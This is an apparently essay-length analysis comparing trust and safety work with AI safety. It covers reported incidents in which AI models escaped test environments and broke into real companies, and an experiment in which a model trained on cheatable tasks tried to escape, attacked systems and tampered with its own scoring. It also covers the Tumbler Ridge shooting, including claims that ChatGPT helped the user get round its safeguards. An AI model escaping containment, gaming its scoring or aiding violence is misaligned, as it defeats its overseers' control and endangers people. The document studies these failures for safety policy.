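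Finding out why the models behaved this way took other skills. Researchers edited the evidence in front of a model to see whether its actions changed, and examined activity inside it for signs that its statements did not match its internal state. They also built a simulated version of the worst incident. Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The researchers could not find a single root cause. A platform investigator's training would not have helped much with that search. Without an answer, the company can block the behaviour but cannot be confident that it has removed it.

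### When the first incident may be the last

Trust and safety teams can learn from cases of fraud because a platform can survive thousands of them, but a catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it.

Anthropic's response to the incidents shows how much a company can do by learning from cases. The company paused some tests and training, and added a classifier that stops a model when it tries to get out of a test environment. It asked outside testers to check that each environment is sealed and to state in the instructions which targets are allowed. Its staff also searched about 481 million records of model activity the way a platform would look for a rare kind of abuse, with a simple filter followed by a closer review. The filter picked out 9.2 million records, Claude reviewed them, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

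All this was possible because the incidents did limited damage. Alexander had hoped in 2022 that the first failures would be small, and these were. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models, but its pre-release checks still did not reveal anything this severe. Minor incidents therefore help only if someone can tell which of them will lead to something worse.

Alignment researchers can also learn by causing a failure on purpose. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks on which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and interfered with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The experiment supports the company's view that cheating in training can lead to wider misbehaviour, although a fault that researchers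 create deliberately may differ from one that develops unnoticed.

A company can prepare for weapons misuse before an incident. Anthropic, for example, turned on its stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in case the model could help someone build a weapon. Threat modelling works here because governments and scientists know roughly what an attacker would need. Nobody knows as much about how a highly capable system might go wrong by itself, so the objection is much more serious for misalignment than for misuse.

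### What practitioners want from the debate

Some trust and safety professionals think AI safety has drawn attention away from their work. In *Between Hype and Hesitancy*, Sullivan and Badiei (2024) complain that human extinction scenarios often drive the discussion and obscure what is already happening. Both work for the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, whose members are technology companies. They point out that trust and safety teams have used automation since the first spam filters, and that AI now helps them find abuse and spares staff from seeing some of the worst material. After talking to a dozen companies, they expected people and software to keep sharing the work. They conclude that companies should improve their use of the technology rather than abandon it, a conclusion the partnership's members would welcome.

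The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (August 2025) argues that the debate about AI risk concentrates on models and neglects the products that people use. For example, search engines had archived users' conversations with a chatbot. The fault lay in how the two services interacted, not in the model's behavior or any user's intent, so testing the model would not have revealed it. Trust and safety teams look for such faults whenever a company launches a feature.

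The same article claims that "the most pressing AI risks are not hypothetical", giving self-harm and fake sexual images as examples. Those harms remain urgent, but the contrast with hypothetical risks was weaker a year later, after models had broken into real companies. The break-ins also support the article's point about products, since an open internet connection allowed a model's dangerous tendency to cause actual damage.

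Vykhrest is more interested in what the two fields could teach each other, and offers five lessons from platforms:

- Safety is partly a social problem, so companies should put specialists such as child psychologists on the team and not merely consult them.
- Building safety in from the start works better than adding it after launch.
- Companies should disclose their failures before somebody leaks them.
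- Any technology used widely enough will cause harm that nobody predicted, so a company needs ways to notice and respond quickly.
- People whom a system may hurt should help design it, and companies should pay them for their time.

Vykhrest accepts that alignment, the study of models' inner workings, and autonomous systems raise new technical problems, and does not claim that these lessons solve everything. All five lessons apply readily to misuse and to badly designed products, and a company that sells a companion chatbot to teenagers, for example, could follow them all.

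Disclosure and quick response seem the most useful for misalignment. Platforms had no formal way to share intelligence on terrorists until they founded GIFCT, years after Islamic State propaganda began to spread. By contrast, OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records and publish what it found within days. Building safety in from the start is also good advice, but it assumes that engineers know how, and for alignment they often do not. Consulting the people at risk is harder, because a system that escaped control could endanger almost anyone.

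### Three definitions of AI safety

Some of this disagreement is about what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions:

- The Safety Conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems.
- The Catastrophic Conception includes only, or mainly, research on catastrophic harm from future systems.
- The Engineering Conception includes research that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards, estimating how likely they are and reducing the overall risk.

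These definitions describe a research field, so they cover daily enforcement only by extension. If they are extended to the kinds of work done in trust and safety and neighbouring fields, which work counts as AI safety depends on the definition.

| Work | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing down a romance scam | Included | Excluded | Partly included, for the detection software |
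| Blocking help with biological weapons | Included | Included | Included |
| Studying why a model acts recklessly | Included | Included if the results apply to future systems | Included |
| Arguing about whether advanced AI would seek power | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Hearing an appeal against a mistaken ban | Doubtful | Excluded | Excluded |

Appeals are a doubtful fit for AI safety even under its broadest definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave questions of power and legitimacy out of AI safety, and they regard accountability as mainly a matter of justice for people who have already been harmed. Giving a banned user a fair hearing is partly that kind of justice. Much of what trust and safety has learned about governing users would therefore fall outside AI safety, however broadly it is defined.

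Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the Safety Conception. They argue that it explains why such varied research belongs to one field and would reduce harm by making projects compete on their merits. They would also stop AI companies from having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They respond to the fear that catastrophic risks would then lose out by saying that work on those risks would still get priority if it prevented the most harm, which they suspect it would not.

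This answer is unlikely to satisfy the AI safety camp, because nobody can measure the merits of preventing something that has never happened. A funder could count the scams that one project stopped, but would have to guess how much another project had reduced the chance of losing control of AI. Projects with countable results would tend to win funding, whether or not they were more valuable.

The argument from common causes is limited as well. Hate speech and bomb-making instructions may both come from the text a model learned from, but Anthropic suspects that the reckless behavior it saw in tests came partly from tasks that rewarded cheating. Cleaning up the text would not correct that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves note that autonomous systems pose dangers beyond the harm people do with them.

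### Different answers for misuse and misalignment

Harvey is largely right about misuse. To try to stop criminals from using a model to spread a disease, people write policies, build classifiers, investigate accounts and ban users, as trust and safety teams have done for years. They need additional knowledge, much of it from weapons experts, and they have to act before the first case. Neither requirement puts them in a different field, since child-safety teams also depend on outside specialists, and platforms try to anticipate abuse when they launch a product. This work counts as AI safety even under the Catastrophic Conception, though most other trust and safety work does not.

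Trust and safety professionals have skills that are useful for dealing with misalignment. They know how to search huge numbers of records for rare events, check whether reviewers are dismissing real alarms, and distrust a suspect's own explanation. Anthropic needed all of these skills in 2026. They help a company discover and contain what a model has done, but the AI safety camp also wants to know what a more capable model will do when nobody can check its work. Trust and safety has no method for answering that question, and Vykhrest, who knows both fields, does not claim that it does.

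## When an AI company should tell the police about a user

Social networks have long had to judge whether a user's violent posts are serious enough to report to the police. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025 over a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It closed her account but did not call the police, and eight months later she killed eight people. Deciding when to report violent users is ordinary trust and safety work, but AI ethics scholars and AI safety researchers would also have reason to study the case.

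### From the first flag to the shooting

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the main events (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, and human reviewers then had to determine whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its test for a referral. Van Rootselaar then used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. The company found that account only after her name became public.

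On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

What happened inside OpenAI in June 2025 is less certain. According to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, Van Rootselaar described gun violence over several days and about a dozen employees discussed her messages. Some of them urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. British Columbia goes further in a lawsuit covered by Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, which alleges that the review team recommended a referral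 and the company's leaders refused. Overruling the team whose job was to judge such cases would be harder to defend than settling a disagreement among a dozen employees.

The two sides also dispute what ChatGPT told her. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) recounts a Mother Jones report, which quoted unnamed sources, that the chatbot helped her get around its safeguards and gave her advice about weapons. OpenAI accuses the people suing it of quoting selectively. In a court filing described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company counted over 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and over 500 suggestions that she seek professional help.

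These figures help OpenAI less than they seem to. In the same filing, OpenAI said that Van Rootselaar disliked the more cautious answers she got after updates in autumn 2025. Her first account had been closed since June, so she must have been using another one. ChatGPT was steering her towards help while enforcement staff did not know she had come back. A refusal may prevent one dangerous answer, but it won't alert anyone unless the company also watches for accounts that get a lot of refusals.

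### What counts as imminent

OpenAI has not published its original criteria in full. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", while O'Leary wrote of credible and imminent *planning*. O'Leary's standard is narrower, since someone can be dangerous before making any plan.

Three invented users illustrate the difficulty. A man tells a chatbot that on Friday he will shoot his former manager with the rifle in his car. He has named a target, a means and a time, and almost any company would call the police. A teenager and a novelist each spend several evenings describing shootings at an unnamed school. A test that requires a target, a means and a time would probably catch only the man. A looser test might not distinguish the teenager from the novelist, because they may type very similar things.

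OpenAI has loosened its threshold for referring users to the police. According to O'Leary, reviewers may now refer a user who has not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack, if there are other signs of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

OpenAI's public statement of April 2026 still used the word "imminent". But the attack came eight months after the ban, which is not imminent in any ordinary sense. If OpenAI really would report the same account now, its reviewers must be reading the word loosely or treating the conversations as a sign of lasting danger. Either reading could cover many people who will never hurt anyone. The April statement does not give the number of similar accounts OpenAI would also refer, which is a harder test than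 deciding with hindsight that one account deserved a referral.

O'Leary wrote that the changes had begun "over the past several months", so at least some probably came before the shooting. Nothing in the letter suggests that staff rechecked accounts they had banned under the old, stricter test. Platforms often recheck old decisions after changing a rule, and doing so here might have flagged the shooter's account again.

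Some employees thought the problem went beyond one case. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 2 May that OpenAI staff had warned internally about failures to alert the police when users described plans for violence. The sources were anonymous, so the report is weak evidence of how often these failures happened. But it suggests that the April statement, published four days earlier, had not settled the argument inside the company.

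### The lawsuits

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with a severe brain injury, sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, there were 37 claims by September, most of them in California, after 30 new plaintiffs joined. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying it had walked away from mediation. On 21 September the province and the local school board filed their own suit in the federal court in San Francisco. The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter, while the province's case focuses on OpenAI's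 failure to notify the police.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims. It argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools, and because many of the witnesses and records are there. The province's attorney general replies that OpenAI made the decision in the United States. OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to warn anybody. It filed the motion making this argument weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

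OpenAI also tried to keep the conversations secret. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which limits when a company may disclose its users' communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments on 3 December. She noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the conversations released on 8 December, apart from the parts about making weapons. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI should have called the police, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

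### What the law requires

In 2025, neither country had a general law that clearly required a chatbot company to report a user who might become violent. The US duty to report CSAM had no clear equivalent for threats of violence.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, partly in response to the shooting. If a user expressed an intention to hurt somebody, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to support from a human being, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) explains that companies would also have to report their criteria for notifying the police. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

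That still falls short of a duty to report. A company could disclose a high threshold and follow it, although ignoring the commission's guidelines might make it look negligent in court. None of this is in force. On 5 December the bill was still before a parliamentary committee, which will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

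State legislators in the United States introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the usual contents of such bills under six headings, including transparency, age checks and liability. Reporting to the police is not one of the headings, though a bill could include it under another. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington passed laws on companion chatbots, but the crisis measures described in MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) are for users who talk about harming themselves.

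The pressure in the United States has come more from lawsuits. In June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, as Tulfo and Liu (2026) report in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*. Among other things, Florida alleges that a gunman asked ChatGPT for advice before he killed two people at Florida State University in 2025.

### The therapist's duty to warn

OpenAI told the court that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from a California case. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the state's supreme court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable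 care to protect the intended victim. California later narrowed the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) points out that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. There are good reasons to hesitate before doing so. A therapist has training and a licence, sees a limited number of patients, and can ask what someone meant. OpenAI's reviewers read transcripts of people they have never met, whom software has picked out from hundreds of millions of users. Even the rule for therapists might not have covered Van Rootselaar, unless the June conversations pointed to particular people she wanted to kill.

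In some respects, though, the comparison with a therapist counts against OpenAI. A therapist has to rely on memory and notes, while OpenAI could reread every word. The judge also wrote that Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems, so the company knew, or could have known, that it was dealing with someone vulnerable. And a therapist who hears a threat has done nothing to help carry it out. If the plaintiffs are right that ChatGPT gave useful advice, OpenAI's responsibility would rest partly on ChatGPT's answers as well as on the company's silence. The claim about ChatGPT's advice could succeed even if the court found no duty to warn.

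The Tarasoff case also shows that telling the police may not be enough. British Columbia's complaint states that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." It could have, but officers might also have visited, found no grounds to act, and left.

### A lower or a higher threshold

The first argument for a lower threshold is that a mistaken referral may give someone a frightening afternoon, while a missed one may lead to eight deaths. Police can also combine clues held by different companies. Van Rootselaar had allegedly also simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. Each company saw only the activity on its own platform, and a police officer who saw both might have taken them more seriously, especially alongside records of weapons or earlier calls to the house.

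Banning a dangerous user without telling anyone is also a poor compromise. The user learns that someone has noticed, and the company can no longer see what the user is doing. Van Rootselaar soon returned to ChatGPT, and she could have gone to a competitor just as easily.

The main argument for a higher threshold is that it would reduce the number of people a company reports by mistake. In the earlier hypothetical example about rare abuse, more than half of the cases left after human review were false alarms, about 1,000 a day. Sending all the remaining cases to the police would overwhelm officers and make the real cases harder to find. NCMEC reviews reports of child abuse before they reach detectives, but no comparable organization reviews reports of violent threats. O'Leary instead promised Canada a direct line to the police, which is faster but leaves all the sorting to the company and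 the officers.

How the police respond to reports matters as much as how many they receive. Suppose a looser reporting threshold sends them 5,000 more names a year, including one person who is going to kill eight people. Many people would accept 4,999 unnecessary phone calls to save those eight lives, but far fewer would accept 4,999 visits by armed officers, some of them to people in a mental health crisis, because a few of those visits could end in injury or death. A company can't sensibly choose a threshold without knowing how the police will respond.

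Reporting users to the police also reduces privacy, including for innocent users. Bill C-34 would exclude private messaging to protect privacy but would cover chatbots, so a threat typed to a friend and the same threat typed to ChatGPT would fall under different rules. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects. The more closely a company has to follow official guidelines on what to hand over, the more its searches will look like searches by the state.

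If users know that a chatbot may report them, those in distress may stop confiding in it. Some would be better off talking to a person, but others would talk to nobody or switch to an open-weight model with no reviewers. OpenAI's filing contains a hint of such switching. The company says that after ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar more cautious answers, she announced that she would use other AI tools, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that she left, and a single case is weak evidence. But if the account is accurate, making one chatbot stricter did not make her less dangerous.

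Companies could reduce some of these harms if they had options besides banning a user or calling the police. OpenAI can notify parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and in April it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact. Both measures are mainly for users who may harm themselves. Parental notices also require linked accounts, and a teenager who opens a second account to get around a ban is unlikely to link it. A visit from an unarmed local crisis team would have suited the case better, but no AI company can provide such a team.

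A somewhat lower threshold than OpenAI's original test seems right, mainly because that test required details that a dangerous person has no reason to type. But the company should then publish how many users it refers and how often the police find a real danger. Without such figures, a company that fears lawsuits will tend to report too many people, because a lawsuit over a killer it failed to report can bankrupt it, which a lawsuit from a wrongly reported novelist probably can't. O'Leary promised to work with Canada on transparency about referrals.

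### What each group would examine first

The comparison below is inferred from each group's usual concerns, except where it names someone who has stated the view.

A trust and safety worker would begin by asking whether the user had opened other accounts, what the reviewers saw, who was allowed to decide, and whether anyone recorded why managers disagreed with staff. The worker would then ask why the system for catching returning users had failed, because that failure will recur under any referral rule. Someone who asks these questions assumes that the company will keep reading and judging users' conversations.

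An AI ethics scholar would probably start with that assumption. A private company decided whether a town would learn of a possible danger, using a standard it had written itself and could change at any time. The scholar would also ask whether the looser standard will harm some groups more, either because the software flags their dialect more often or because police visits are more dangerous for them. The scholar might also question offering such a chatbot to teenagers at all.

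An AI safety researcher would look at the model. If OpenAI's figures and the Mother Jones reports are both accurate, ChatGPT refused her many times but helped her on other occasions, so its developers could not make it follow their rules reliably. Some direct evidence of this outlook comes from *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026). Asked about Bill C-34, Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, said the government would have to go further on chatbots' sycophancy, their tendency to flatter and agree with users. He was talking about the bill in general, not about when to call the police.

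The company would have faced the decision of June 2025 even if the model had been fixed, because someone can describe a planned attack to a chatbot that answers perfectly. Legislators should answer the ethics scholar's question about who sets the standard, and Bill C-34 would give a public regulator part of that role. But when a conversation is flagged, somebody still has to read it and decide whether to tell anyone, and trust and safety is the only one of the three outlooks with a method for that.

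According to The Wall Street Journal, some of the employees who read Van Rootselaar's conversations rightly wanted to tell the police but could not. This is a reason to let such staff decide for themselves, or at least to require managers who overrule them to explain why in writing. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed how many other users the same employees had wanted to report, and what happened to those users.

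## Whether the profession speaks for itself in AI debates

To pass the fourth test for a constituency, trust and safety professionals would need a public voice on AI risk that is independent of their employers. They faced complaints about their silence well before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The public learned from anonymous sources in a newspaper that people inside OpenAI had argued over calling the police.

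### Casey Newton's complaint and the replies

In July 2025 the journalist Casey Newton went to TrustCon hoping to hear someone object in public to what platforms had done that year. Meta had changed its rules to allow some hateful remarks about women, immigrants and transgender people. NBC had reported hundreds of posts an hour on X advertising child sexual abuse material, after X stopped using an outside company's detection service. Newton wrote in Platformer that he had waited more than six months for a single leader in the field to resign, write an article or talk to a reporter on the record.

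The conference did not change Newton's mind. Charlotte Willner, TSPA's executive director, said in her opening speech that many things were not getting better and that norms and institutions had proved fragile. She cited "making Grok AI — for kids!" as a questionable choice but gave no other names. Most panels covered practical matters such as age checks, "nudification" apps and moderation software. Newton feared that trust and safety would come to resemble human resources, a department that seems to exist for people's benefit but mainly protects the company from legal trouble.

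The column drew more responses than almost any other edition of the newsletter, and Newton published a selection in Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025). Several readers thought Newton had underestimated how frightened people were. They recalled the harassment of Yoel Roth after he quit as Twitter's head of trust and safety, and they described websites that publish the personal details of people who speak out. They also feared for their careers, because Meta, Google and X had all moved in the same direction and none of them might hire someone who had criticised one. The fear of harassment is clearly justified. TSPA's code of conduct treats even a member's name and employer as confidential, because people angry about a platform's decision may target its staff.

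Other readers believed that speaking out would achieve nothing. Facebook's employees had some leverage in 2020, before the layoffs. The readers were probably right that one more critic would not have changed Meta's rules in 2025. But nobody will speak out if everyone expects to be the only critic, and a joint statement would have spread the risk among its signers.

Chris Roberts, a trust and safety leader writing in a personal capacity, argued that the work "can only be successful" behind the scenes, where staff write guidance, interpret difficult cases and press for user safety. This is a good reason to keep quiet about methods, since explaining how a team catches scammers helps the scammers. An executive may also stop consulting an employee who talks to reporters. The argument is weaker for policy. Meta had announced its new rules itself, so an employee could have criticised them without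 revealing anything confidential.

A former employee of a big platform called the people at TrustCon "cogs" and said that criticising them was "just punching down". Executives did make the decisions, and it would be unfair to expect a contract moderator to challenge Meta. But Newton was criticising leaders, and a head of department can survive a public resignation more easily than most of their staff can.

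The replies give good reasons for individuals to stay silent, but they largely confirm that the silence was real. They do not explain why an association could not have spoken for its frightened members.

### Why TSPA does not lobby

TSPA has ruled out speaking for the profession in AI debates. Under its antitrust policy, updated in March 2025, it does not lobby, ask members to lobby, or try to influence the trust and safety policies of the companies that support it. Its members work for competing companies, so an agreement among them could look like collusion.

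Antitrust law does not require TSPA to abstain so completely, however. The same policy lists lobbying among the things competitors may lawfully do together. TSPA also describes itself on its website as a 501(c)(6) organisation, a type of association that US tax law allows to lobby. It has therefore chosen to stay out of politics, possibly because companies would be less willing to pay for their staff to join a body that criticised them. This choice has helped it bring together people from hundreds of companies, but it means the field's largest professional body has no position on most of what its members argue about.

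Even if TSPA took a position on AI, it would not necessarily be the members' position, because members have no authority over how TSPA is governed. The code of conduct also asks members not to disparage other organisations' approaches and not to do anything in TSPA's spaces that could endanger their jobs. They can still speak elsewhere, but without the association's backing.

### Responsibility without authority

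Weigl and Bodó (2025), in *Trust and Safety: What's in a name?*, asked whether trust and safety teams could serve as a bridge between platforms and the public interest. In semi-structured interviews with professionals, they looked for "facework", a sociological term for the way an institution's representatives win trust by dealing with people directly. For example, a bank manager does facework when meeting a customer to explain why the bank refused a loan.

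Weigl and Bodó concluded that trust and safety staff lack the visibility, resources and authority to do their jobs properly, and that many companies are giving the work a lower priority. Charlotte Willner had earlier been blunter about visibility, telling Newton that "nobody is supposed to see you." Someone who loses an account usually gets an automated notice and never meets the person who wrote the rule.

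The profession's silence may reflect its low visibility and lack of power more than a lack of courage. People whom outsiders never meet have no ready audience, and they cannot promise the public much if they have no power to change the product. But interviews are better evidence of how powerless staff feel than of how little power they have, because an employee may never learn that a warning changed an executive's mind.

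*Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* (Skeadas, Louie and Roberts, 2026) describes how such powerlessness may cause moral injury, which is damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. Researchers who worked with Vietnam veterans first described it as the result of betrayal by a legitimate authority when the stakes were high. Later studies of veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan paid more attention to what the soldiers themselves had done or failed to do.

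Suppose an investigator finds that adults are using a chatbot to practise deceiving children. She proposes a fix, but her managers put it off for a year and then promote her for excellent work. Skeadas and colleagues describe the mixture of pride and shame that such an experience can produce, and they doubt that individual therapy can resolve it. Some of the OpenAI employees who wanted to contact the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar may feel something similar.

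Skeadas and colleagues argue by analogy with soldiers and offer no measurements of trust and safety staff. Their figure that at least half of combat veterans show signs of moral injury doesn't show how common it is at a technology company. They accept that people close to combat may have worse symptoms, and they call for research. That research would have to separate moral injury from ordinary exhaustion, since trust and safety staff also complain about the speed and volume of their work. The distinction matters because shorter hours would help with exhaustion, but employees with a moral injury may need some power over the decisions that caused it.

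### The American visa restrictions

In May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that he would deny visas to foreigners he considered complicit in censoring Americans. On 2 December the State Department extended the policy to ordinary technology workers in a cable to its missions about H-1B visas, which are for highly skilled workers. The cable's heading began "BE ON THE LOOKOUT", according to Bloomberg's *US to Boost H-1B Vetting Over Speech ‘Censorship’ Concerns* (2025).

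NPR's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing ‘censorship’* gives more of the leaked cable's text. Consular officers had to search applicants' CVs, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety. If they found evidence that an applicant had taken part in censorship, they were to seek a refusal. A State Department spokesperson declined to discuss the cable but said the government did not want foreigners coming "to work as censors muzzling Americans". The spokesperson also recalled that social media companies had locked President Trump's accounts.

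Alice Goguen Hunsberger, who has worked in trust and safety at OpenAI and Grindr, told NPR that the field also protects children and prevents fraud and sextortion, and that it needs people who know other languages and cultures. OpenAI's romance scam case supports her point about languages, because the gang used Chinese and Indonesian. Dave Willner also commented in a Washington Post story listed by the Berkman Klein Center. By then Hunsberger was at Musubi and Willner at Zentropi, which both make moderation software, so both criticised the government from outside the large platforms.

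On 23 December Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and the others led groups that study online hate and disinformation or help victims of abuse. One of those four, Imran Ahmed, was living there as a permanent resident and had to go to court to prevent his detention.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 individual and organisational members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026 after some of its foreign members had stopped speaking in public or going to conferences. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy on 14 July. He found in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) that it probably violated the First Amendment because it burdened speech on the basis of viewpoint. *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law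 to Silence Technology Researchers*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition, summarises his objection as being that the government was excluding people for "pro-moderation" work but not people on the other side of the debate. On 4 November the judge resolved a dispute about the scope of the suspension in the coalition's favour, according to the institute's case page, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The case continues, so the policy could still return.

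The cable cannot explain the silence that Newton complained about five months earlier, although Rubio had announced the underlying policy by then. It does make later silence more reasonable, especially for staff whose right to live in the United States depends on a visa. Americans also had a warning in what happened to the Stanford Internet Observatory, where David Thiel audited LAION-5B. Boasberg recounted that it lost its funding and leadership under pressure from a congressional inquiry and private lawsuits, and eventually wound down.

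The restrictions also led a professional body, the Integrity Institute, to oppose the US government in court. *Amicus Briefs Say Trump Immigration Policy Chills Researchers’ Speech* (Bhatti and Muchhal, 2026) describes the brief the institute filed in support of the coalition. In it, the institute explained how trust and safety teams deal with illegal material, scams and harassment, and argued that foreign staff connect a platform with their country's government, civil society and advertisers. The institute defended its members' freedom to do their work, but took no position on AI risk in the brief.

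### Power through compliance

An employee who cannot criticise the company in public may still be able to warn it that it is about to break the law. The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create and to pay for independent audits. Violations can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. These platforms must also have compliance officers who are independent of the business side and have enough authority, resources and access to senior management. The Act therefore requires some of what Weigl and Bodó found missing, though the officers may be lawyers who have never investigated abuse.

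Suppose a platform's software starts recommending teenagers' accounts to adult strangers. Without the act, a trust and safety manager has to persuade the product team to accept slower growth. Under the act, the manager can record the danger in a risk assessment that auditors and regulators will read. The product team can still refuse to change anything, but its managers would later have to explain why they ignored a written warning.

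Newton blamed the act for helping to turn an idealistic effort to promote human rights into "a dull compliance regime". Matheus Bevilacqua, who worked in trust and safety at Uber and Zoom, agreed. He told Newton that the industry used to ask how it could prevent harm but now often asks, "What's the minimum we need to do to avoid fines or regulatory action?" In *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, Jackson (2025) reports a related warning that companies will concentrate on problems they can measure and neglect harder ones.

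An employee of a large platform answered Newton that the act raises the minimum standard without limiting how much more platforms can do, and that "the idealism you eulogize did not work." Jackson also doubts idealism, noting that Meta's share price reached a record after the company relaxed its hate speech rules. He thinks state power may be the only thing short of a mass consumer movement that can change these companies' behaviour, citing Brazil, where platforms obeyed a supreme court that threatened to ban X. He also sees a danger in this, because companies have given in to authoritarian governments in much the same way.

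One side compares compliance with the most ambitious teams of the late 2010s and sees a loss, while the other compares it with a company whose executives have lost interest in safety and sees a gain. The second comparison is more relevant now, because the ambitious teams depended on executives who have since changed their minds. However, compliance does little to help the profession speak publicly, because a risk assessment is the company's document, and an employee who has used one to win an argument has one less reason to go to a newspaper.

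This source of power has also drawn staff into a dispute between governments. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking the act's transparency rules. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. A State Department official cited the visa policy when recommending that Rubio find Ahmed deportable. The cable listed "compliance" among the kinds of work to look for, so an engineer who helped a platform follow European law could have had trouble getting an American visa.

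### What the professional bodies have said about AI

The Integrity Institute comes closest to having a public voice on AI. In October 2025, eleven members signed its *Response to European Commission’s Consultation on Transparency Requirements for Certain AI Systems* (2025), which describes new technologies that the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act might cover. Members also responded when CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, requested information about securing AI agents.

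Two other responses dealt with online services more generally. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Ofcom’s Consultation on Additional Safety Measures* (2025) covered livestreaming, child safety and the systems that recommend content. Its *Response to Australia's Draft Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026) covered topics such as age checks and parental consent. These two and the AI Act response list 21 contributors in total, two of whom worked on all three. Some practitioners will evidently sign technical advice to a regulator, even if few will criticise an employer in public.

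Such advice helps officials write workable rules, but it falls short of a position on AI risk. That would cover questions such as whether companies should delay dangerous models, how much they should spend on preventing misuse, and whether loss of control is a serious possibility.

Other organisations close to the field speak more often, but they represent other groups. The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership was representing companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple when it objected to British guidance on age checks in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Tech industry group pushes back against Ofcom age assurance guidance*. The partnership also leads much of the field's work on standards. Child-safety charities such as the IWF campaign about AI and have influenced British law, but they speak on behalf of abused children, and their campaigns would be much the same if no platform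 employed a trust and safety team. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Introducing the Trust & Safety Advisory Group* describes a panel that includes a vice president of the dating service Hinge. The panel gives practitioners a route to policymakers, but through a think tank that chose them.

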